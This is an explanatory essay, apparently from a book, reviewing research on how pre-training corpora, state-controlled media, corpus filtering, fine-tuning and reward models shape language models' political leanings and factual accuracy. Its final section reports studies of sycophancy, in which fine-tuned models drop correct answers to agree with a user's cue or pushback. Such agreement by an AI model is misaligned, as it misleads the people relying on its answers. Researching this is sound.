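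The scores for text and answers rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.87 in the 2025 version and 0.88 in the revision, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. For Pythia alone, the revision's correlation was not statistically significant.

The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on only eight issues. Even if the issues were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.98. They are not independent, since writers who favour a larger welfare state often favour environmental regulation too. The correlation largely reflects the left lean of both the corpora and the models. Some of the questions also don't closely match the documents. On foreign policy, the statements were mostly about the European Union, while the documents covered topics such as the Middle East, Russia's war in Ukraine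 and US trade.

A bigger difficulty is that the corpora are very similar. In the revision, the stance scores of any two pre-training corpora correlated at 0.93 or more, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. OLMo's answers would therefore fit the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, almost as well as they fit OLMo's own. With so little variation between corpora, the study can't show that a model gets its politics from its own training text, and Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between training text and answers does not establish causation. That correlation is still what one would expect if the text were the cause.

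*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined the political leaning of C4, a training corpus. For 15 contested topics, the researchers had language models annotate documents from several political points of view. The corpus leaned clearly left on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, but was fairly balanced on economic topics. The released code, *Political Bias Detection in Language Models*, uses ChatGPT and Claude as annotators, which could share the slant the study was looking for.

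That second result fits poorly with the counts from RefinedWeb, where 1,153 documents opposed liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation and privatisation) and only 397 supported it. Part of the reason may be that Ceron and colleagues scored only documents already labelled left or right, and over two thirds of those were left. Documents on this issue are also hard to label. Two people who labelled a sample agreed less about liberal economic policy than about any other issue, with a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

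The link between C4 and models' answers also looks weaker. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, the correlation over the 15 topics was 0.56 for Meta's small Llama 3.2 model and 0.40 for Google's Gemma 3, and the Gemma result was not statistically significant. A weak correlation is not very surprising, because neither company has said that C4 was the main corpus for these models.

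To test whether training text causes a model's political slant, researchers have to change the text and see whether the model changes. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models that were already old. They continued pre-training each model separately on six collections of text, with left, centre and right collections from news sites and another three from the forum Reddit. They then scored the models on the Political Compass Test, whose scales run from −10 to 10.

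The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, but most shifts were small. Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news.

The experiment by Feng and colleagues is evidence that political text can cause a political shift in a model, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a current chatbot. They fed the models partisan text in one block at the end of training, whereas a normal corpus mixes left, right and a vast amount of neutral text throughout. Röttger and colleagues also found that answers to the questionnaire depend on wording. RoBERTa did not write answers to it, and Feng and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the model gave to words like "agree" and "oppose"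 in a blank.

### What would a balanced corpus balance?

If text does shape answers, balancing the corpus is an obvious remedy, but "balanced" could mean several incompatible things. For the pension bill, a developer could include equal numbers of documents for and against, or match the proportions to the vote (240 to 210), the opinion polls, or the readership of the outlets. Giving every outlet the same weight would produce yet another mix, in which a small partisan site counts as much as a national newspaper.

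How far RefinedWeb appears to lean left depends on the standard used to judge it. Of the 94 American news sites, 79% lean left, so RefinedWeb's left-leaning share of 86% is 7 percentage points too high if the corpus should reflect the popular press as it exists, and 36 points too high if each side should get half.

The labels are also based on the American political spectrum. The 2026 classifier's instructions define left as Democratic or progressive and right as Republican or conservative. The classifier would therefore probably label an article defending tax-funded health care as left, even though Britain's main conservative party also supports such a system.

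Even equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would differ in content. Ceron and colleagues found that right-leaning documents on climate stressed economic stability and doubts about fast regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency and scientific authority. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and adding false documents to balance the two sides would make the model less accurate.

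Ceron and colleagues also raise the option of removing heavily politicised text before pre-training. I think this would be hard to do well. The text would be selected by the kind of classifier that treats "estate tax" as a left-wing phrase, and the model would probably contain less political knowledge, a loss that outweighs the benefit in a system that people ask about the news.

### Publishers that shut crawlers out

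Publishers are also changing the mix of training text by asking AI crawlers to stay out. A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a public file called robots.txt, which crawlers are expected to obey but can ignore. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the share for reputable sites was 23%.

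Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, matters most for open corpora. By May 2025, 48% of reputable sites barred it, compared with 3% of misinformation sites. If crawlers always complied, a corpus that would otherwise contain 90 reputable pages for every 10 from misinformation sites would keep about 47 of the reputable pages and just under 10 of the others. Misinformation sites' share of the corpus would rise from 10% to 17%.

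The real difference in access between reputable and misinformation sites may be smaller than their robots.txt files suggest, because some sites block visitors that identify themselves as AI crawlers, whatever the file permits. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request.

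Some campaigners infer from the blocking that training text is becoming more conservative and less accurate. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) announced an analysis of 27 crawlers and 153 American outlets, in which crawlers could reach less than 40% of the material on centre-left sites and nearly 80% on far-right ones. Ceron and colleagues found the opposite lean in actual corpora. Both findings could be right, because the analysis concerns what crawlers may collect now, while the corpora were collected too early to reflect much of the blocking. The Pile dates from 2020 and RefinedWeb from 2023.

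Blocked journalism can still reach a model in several ways. Common Crawl still has copies of pages from before the ban, and other sites quote or reprint articles. Some publishers sell access. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good count about a dozen large licensing agreements covering more than 50 publications. Quality filters may also discard many of the misinformation pages that crawlers are free to take. Even if blocking changed the training corpus, that would not prove that it changed the model's answers, since fine-tuning comes afterwards and blocking can also affect what a chatbot finds in a live search without changing its weights. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had no access to commercial training data and do not claim that blocking has affected it.

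The outlet counts in Ceron and colleagues' revision provide a rough check on whether blocking by publishers has already driven centre-left journalism out of open corpora. Left-leaning sites supplied 85.9% of the documents from the 94 American news sites in RefinedWeb, and 84.6% in Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 corpus released two years later. The fall would likely have been larger if blocking had already had that effect. But Dolma 3 probably still contains many pages that Common Crawl saved before the publishers acted, so the effect may only show up in corpora built from newer crawls.

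## State-controlled media in training text

In many countries the government owns, directs or censors much of the press. State media usually have no paywall and publish a great deal, so crawlers can easily collect their articles, even as independent newspapers shut crawlers out. A model could therefore absorb a government's view of itself from the web, even if its developer is in another country. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of this possibility, five on China and one on 37 other countries.

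China suits the question because some of its state media can be traced. The central government sometimes gives newspapers a finished text to print. Some of the same researchers had earlier searched about 10 million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 and identified 530,694 that probably came from such scripts. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" through officially approved content. The researchers call both collections state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication.

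### Scripted news in an open corpus

The team first looked for this text in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl that includes about 189 million Chinese documents. Software split each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared documents by cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times sequence $i$ occurs in each document. A score of 0 means that the documents have no sequence in common. If two documents are equally long and repeat nothing, a score of 0.2 means that they share a fifth of their sequences. The team counted any pair at or above 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

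About 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media. The rate was 3.28% to 23.98% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and close to the average among documents about football or the weather. State wording is therefore most common in the text from which a model learns about Chinese politics.

Most of the documents counted in the 1.64% share only some passages with a state text rather than reprinting a whole article, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. Much of the overlap probably consists of standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese web. The paper reports that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this compares copied wording anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text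 in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training corpora secret. To find out whether commercial models had seen similar text, the team picked the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue. A phrase counted as memorised if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn the model's continuation into the real ending. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as from a comparison set of common web phrases. One model perfectly completed a string of party slogans that included the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences".

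Slogans may seem easy to guess, but the comparison phrases should have been easier. In CulturaX, 44% of them had only one recorded continuation after the first ten words, against 6% of the state phrases. The completions are good evidence that the commercial models trained on this wording, though not that they trained on the newspaper articles themselves. (Completion tests have wider uses and problems, which come up again under provenance audits.)

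### Training a model on the scripts

A model can memorise a slogan without its answers becoming any more favourable to the party. The third study therefore changed the training text and measured the answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model with 13 billion weights and very little Chinese in its original corpus, and continued its pre-training separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

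- scripted news
- unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

The team trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. Every copy then got the same short fine-tuning in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only this fine-tuning.

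After the model was trained on just 6,400 examples of scripted news, the judge rated its new answer as more favourable to China's government than its old one almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

Scripted news is more formal, more political and more concerned with current events than general web text, and any of these differences could have made the answers more favourable. Unscripted newspaper articles share most of these features, so the gap between the two newspaper groups is better evidence that the scripts themselves have an effect. However, the two groups were matched loosely, using topic categories as broad as "local politics", and scripted articles may still have covered national leaders more often. The state also controls the newspapers that published the unscripted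 articles, so the gap measures what scripting adds to an already controlled press, and the full effect of state control could be larger.

The four versions gave these answers when asked in Chinese, "Is China an autocracy?":

| Additional training text | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| None | Yes. Power is concentrated in the central government. |
| General web text | Yes. It is a unitary state led by the Communist Party. |
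| Unscripted state news | No. It is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
| Scripted state news | No. "China is a democratic country", and its socialist system is a form of democracy. |

The order was less tidy on other questions. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the version trained on unscripted news was the most critical of the four and mentioned that candidates need government approval. The version trained on general web text called the elections fair and described the system as multi-party. Single answers vary too much to prove anything, so the result rests on all 144 questions. The 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much.

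This experiment shows that state-scripted text can cause a pro-government slant, at least in a small open model. As in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the political text came last in training, which probably gave it more influence than earlier text. Llama 2's training data also contained little other Chinese text to counteract it. The result held when the experiment was repeated with the newer Llama 3.1. The slant was weaker when the fine-tuning was in Chinese instead of English, so later training can reduce a slant from pre-training.

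Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was large in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. Of the three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and Korean shares the fewest. English answers shifted too, but less than Chinese ones. If commercial models behave the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

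### The same question in two languages

Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude without state media, but they can compare a model's answers to the same question in different languages. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China in both Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the one that reflected better on its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

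The team then extended the test to four models and 828 questions about six countries, using language models as judges. On China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Answers about Russia and North Korea were often more favourable in Chinese as well, but answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. The results are probably not due to Chinese prompts producing politer answers in general, because that should have made answers about the United States and Britain more favourable too.

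Many of these questions were blunt ones that a user might never ask, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. The fifth study repeated the comparison with real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT through a free research interface, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

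The researchers' wording therefore does not explain the difference. But few users may encounter this difference, since the team estimated that only 1.7% of Chinese-language WildChat conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a small hand-checked sample of those conversations, about half the users wanted help writing text such as school essays, and only 30% were looking for an answer.

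### Thirty-seven other countries

The results so far could be specific to China or the Chinese language. The sixth study covered 37 other countries, from Turkmenistan and Vietnam to Poland and Norway. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language, a condition that excludes languages such as Spanish, whose web text comes from many countries with different kinds of press. The team asked four models 134 questions about each country, in English and in the national language, and compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles.

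The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between the languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language.

Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Several also have little text online, and a model might give blander, more polite answers in a language that is rare in its training data. The team tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same national languages, and the pattern did not appear. The original pattern also held when the comparison language was Spanish instead of English, and for three of the four models when it was Chinese. These checks make a general effect of language less likely. Part of the trend could still come from the countries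 with a free press, where competition between outlets may lead to more negative news.

The mechanism may extend beyond news and authoritarian governments. In a smaller test on national vaccine schedules, the team found signs that public health agencies can also influence models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country.

### Rival explanations

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without pressure from the state. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, since even general Chinese web text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had a larger effect, so state media seem to have an additional influence, but the audits of commercial models can't separate the two. It may not be possible to separate them fully, because censorship also shapes what ordinary people post.

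A second difficulty is that companies keep their commercial training secret. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filtered out much of the state media, or whether their fine-tuning affected English and Chinese answers differently. Bladon and Bent report a rival finding, which belongs with the later tests that separate the effects of training text from those of fine-tuning. The fourth, fifth and sixth studies all rely on differences between answers to prompts in different languages, so another cause of those differences would weaken all three.

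Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their two collections capture only some of the state's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect influence. The true share of state-influenced text in CulturaX is therefore probably higher than 1.64%, but the scripted news in the Llama experiment was also more tightly controlled and less widely spread than state-influenced text in general. The researchers say that no single study is decisive and argue that state media control best explains all six results together. Their argument is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in a commercial model remains unknown.

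Direct influence over a developer may matter much more than state-controlled media in training text. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both languages.

### The tests repeated on current models

The audited models dated from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced them. Messing (2026), one of the paper's co-authors, reports a repeat of the completion test, the Chinese–English comparison and the cross-country study on current models. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its national language tended to be relative to those in English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation.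 A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.94 to −0.80, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The correlation does not show how large the differences between answers are or what causes them.

The new models also completed far more of the memorised phrases. Larger models memorise more of everything, and the rate for general web text rose too, so this increase alone does not show that companies now train on more state media. The models still completed state phrases at least as often as phrases from general web text.

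DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in both languages, and the most favourable of nine models in each. Messing found official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers. Comparing languages would miss most of this slant, because the comparison only detects differences between a model's answers in each language. A company could also remove the gap by translating every question into English before the model sees it, but the model would still contain whatever it had learned from state media.

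The team did not repeat the training experiment on a current model, so the causal evidence still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The newer results show that commercial models still behave as expected from that evidence.

### Counting state media in 136 countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, taken from the open training corpora FineWeb and FineWeb-2. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls. The labels come from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control.

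Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent jump occurred because publishers began blocking crawlers. The number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while controlled outlets lost far fewer. This effect of blocking was hard to find in the older corpora, although the finding covers only state and public media.

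The 93% is a share of a small total. All state media together made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of the English corpus to about 0.18%. The labels are also from 2025, when the database moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With labels from 2022, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33% in 2013 to 82% in 2025.

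Smaller languages are more exposed to state media, which supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. More than half of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of those come from independent outlets. The Chinese share is only 0.2%, lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX largely because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for the outlets' wording anywhere in the dataset.

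Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreign readers. Li and colleagues' sample on Russia and Ukraine contained 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from state-controlled Ukrainian ones. A Russian outlet might write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one writes that Russia annexed it. A corpus that treats both governments' media the same would contain about 53 times as many articles from the Russian side, though private media could easily outweigh both.

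### Filtering Russian text

Developers can remove state media from the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for an open model in 34 European languages. Tilde first removed sites on public and custom blacklists, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, which apparently publishes propaganda for AI systems to pick up. The remaining Russian text contained a good deal of pro-Kremlin and anti-Ukrainian material, so Tilde used a statistical method to sort this text into 200 groups by vocabulary. It then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

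Bergmanis and colleagues say EU law required them to remove the sanctioned sites. They defend removing whole topics by citing Russian law, under which publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison. They argue that Russian web text on these topics is one-sided because the state has silenced other views, and that a model trained on it would be one-sided too.

Critics could object that this filtering is itself a political choice. Because the filter works by topic, it deletes text by Russian exiles who oppose the war and Ukrainians who write in Russian along with text by Kremlin columnists. Tilde also applied it to only one language. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that writers in the other languages can express a range of views, but the model also covers Serbian, Hungarian and Turkish, and according to Li and colleagues nearly all the state media pages from Serbia, Hungary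 and Turkey come from controlled outlets. Press controls in those countries are milder than in Russia, which may justify treating their languages differently, but someone still has to decide how much state control warrants filtering.

Leaving the text in would be a political choice too, since Russian censors would then decide which views of the war appear in a model's Russian training text. Removing known state outlets is easier to defend than removing text by subject, because it targets the source of the slant and removes less independent writing. But it would miss most of the copied wording that Waight and colleagues found on other sites.

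No one knows whether Tilde's filter made the model's answers more accurate or less slanted. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that it may have removed some of the social and cultural nuance found in Russian forums, and they have not tested the model for political bias. Training the same model with and without the deleted 5% would answer the question, but they could not afford to do so at this scale.

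## Fine-tuning and company instructions

Developers can first change a model's politics by filtering the training corpus, as Tilde did. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights again, using far less text, selected for the purpose. The system prompt adds instructions without changing the weights. Any of these steps can introduce a political slant, intentionally or not.

### Learning from example answers

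Fine-tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. The training algorithm makes every token in these answers more likely, as it did with web pages in pre-training. The model learns the format of a helpful reply, along with anything else the examples have in common. If the example answers about pension reform always open with exhausted manual workers and mention the fund's deficit in the last line, the model can learn that order too.

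People wrote the examples for the first systems of this kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the result reflects "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers. Other contractors, who had not produced training data, liked the answers about as much, so the model had not just learned the first group's quirks. But OpenAI recruited both groups, and the comparison was not about politics.

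According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI gave its contractors detailed instructions for judging whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and revised the instructions during the project. Contractors' political views could still affect how they apply these criteria. One could mark a defence of the higher pension age as harmful to manual workers, while another could mark an attack on it as harmful to young taxpayers.

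Language models now write many of the fine-tuning examples, which is cheaper but can pass one model's tendencies on to the next. The source of the examples may be one reason left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in OLMo's fine-tuning data.

### Learning from comparisons

People or model judges compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a language model altered to give each answer a single score, so that preferred answers score higher. Training normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to rank chatbots politically from left to right. The chatbot then answers new prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point.

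InstructGPT's three stages of fine-tuning used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with a training corpus. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the chatbot directly to minimise this loss:

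$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $D$. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, assigns to an answer, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model, made before this stage, assigns to it. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

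At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1.

The formula doesn't include the reason contractors preferred $y_w$. If they choose answers for their clear layout, and those answers also tend to side with the unions, training can make both features more likely. A single pair like this has little effect, but a small difference repeated across thousands of pairs can matter.

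### The politics of reward models

A reward model scores any statement it is given, so researchers can test it for political bias without asking a chatbot for opinions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Three existing reward models, trained on general human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

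Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true answers to false ones, using material such as science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They trained three sizes of model on each of four datasets, and 11 of the 12 resulting models leaned left. Larger models usually leaned further left. The researchers had removed political content before training, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others.

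Both kinds of reward model favoured the right on taxation, which does not fit well with the idea that the truth leans left. Science questions also cannot settle how high taxes should be. Fulay and colleagues tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a writing style, and found that this probably explained the lean for only one of the four datasets. They left the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have put the left's case more persuasively.

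Elle (2025) later got a different result in *Reward Model Perspectives*, which compared seven reward models' scores for the answers to 493 survey questions with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education, and they tended to match less well for groups with more extreme political views.

Both studies tested UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies also used different measures: Fulay and colleagues recorded which of two partisan statements scored higher, while Elle compared whole distributions of opinion. In Elle's comparison, a reward model that barely distinguishes between the options will resemble a group whose members disagree widely, whatever that group's politics. Elle's result is therefore poor evidence of a conservative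 lean, but it is a good reason not to treat "left-leaning" as a full description of these models.

Balanced comparisons would not guarantee a neutral reward model either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. One developer had used the same preference data to train a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version rated variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version rated variants of "Freedom" highest. The base models already differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data. A political slant could persist in the same way, although the difference between love and freedom is not a left-right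 one. Some of what looks like an effect of fine-tuning may therefore come from pre-training.

### A few slanted examples go a long way

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on 1,000 slanted answers about a single topic. The slant spread to other topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. As few as 100 examples shifted a model, and so did a training set in which only 2% of examples were slanted.

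Those answers took sides on contested political topics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) instead tested material that a business might use without concern. One dataset answered 200 economics questions in dry academic prose from a market-friendly point of view, and another answered the same questions from the left. Neither mentioned parties or politicians, and both passed OpenAI's moderation checks. After training on either dataset, GPT-4.1's answers shifted in the matching political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning.

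On topics outside economics, right-trained models shifted to the right by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-trained models shifted to the left by 0.17. Fifty examples of workplace advice focused on diversity produced a shift of 0.15 to the left. Some answers became extreme. Right-trained models made claims about race and intelligence, and a left-trained model defended political violence.

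Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a "balanced" set of economics answers also moved it to the right. The answers may not have been balanced, or GPT-4.1 may have started to the left of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a developer who tries to fine-tune a model to be neutral will face the same uncertainty.

The effect was weaker under other conditions. Google's Gemma 3 moved only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chatbot training data, the left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift, while the right-trained one still differed significantly on only 2 of 10 dimensions. Commercial developers use far more varied data than either version of this experiment, so an accidental slant in a small part of it would probably have a smaller effect, though Chen and colleagues' 2% result suggests it could still have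 some.

Narrow training can change a model's political answers without giving it a new ideology. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to support "coastal" sports teams and another to support "southern" ones, then asked them nine political questions. The answers became more variable and some moved a long way, but there was no clear reason for those particular changes. Graham and colleagues have better evidence of a coherent shift, because their models moved in opposite directions and hardly changed on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

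Developers can use the same technique openly. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) includes two deliberately tuned models, Rightwing GPT and Leftwing GPT, whose policy recommendations mostly leaned right and left, respectively.

### Teaching new facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. If the example answers contain facts the model didn't learn in earlier training, fine-tuning might teach it to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two groups.

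PaLM 2 learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and it got worse at other questions as it learned them. In the extreme case, the model was trained only on unfamiliar facts. It correctly answered 96% of the test questions it had known best beforehand when training stopped early, but 56% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unfamiliar facts prevented most of the harm.

Two years later, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in newer open models. Accuracy on facts left out of the training data fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but stayed level when the model trained only on facts it already knew.

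To find out why learning new facts makes models worse at recalling old ones, researchers taught models invented facts about things named with either realistic names or random codes. A model that learned that the made-up town of Bergadena is in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random codes caused almost no damage, even after a million new facts. The new facts seem to interfere with similar old ones. If the model had run out of room or developed a general habit of guessing, the random codes would probably have caused similar damage.

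Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points with self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. On ordinary fine-tuning data, where facts appear only incidentally, the same method cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Most facts in the news resemble older ones, as when a new minister takes over an existing post. Fine-tuning a model on this month's appointments could therefore make it less accurate about earlier ones. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and it is unknown how much accuracy a large commercial model would lose.

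### Why models agree with the user

Fine-tuning also helps explain sycophancy, such as ChatGPT's agreement with both of Forum AI's opposing statements about voter ID. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that option C seems right, an irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier answer from the model itself. It measured how often models that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer with it.

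| Model family | Switches by the base model | Switches by the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cue. The raw counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to change. But Gupta and colleagues also report rates for OLMo 2, which switched on 5.3% of the questions it knew as a base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's base model may be an exception because its pre-training data included text written by fine-tuned models, though the researchers could not test this.

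In OLMo 3, more of the sycophancy came from direct preference optimization (DPO) than from the supervised fine-tuning before it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) told the model it was wrong after it had answered a factual question correctly. It abandoned the correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

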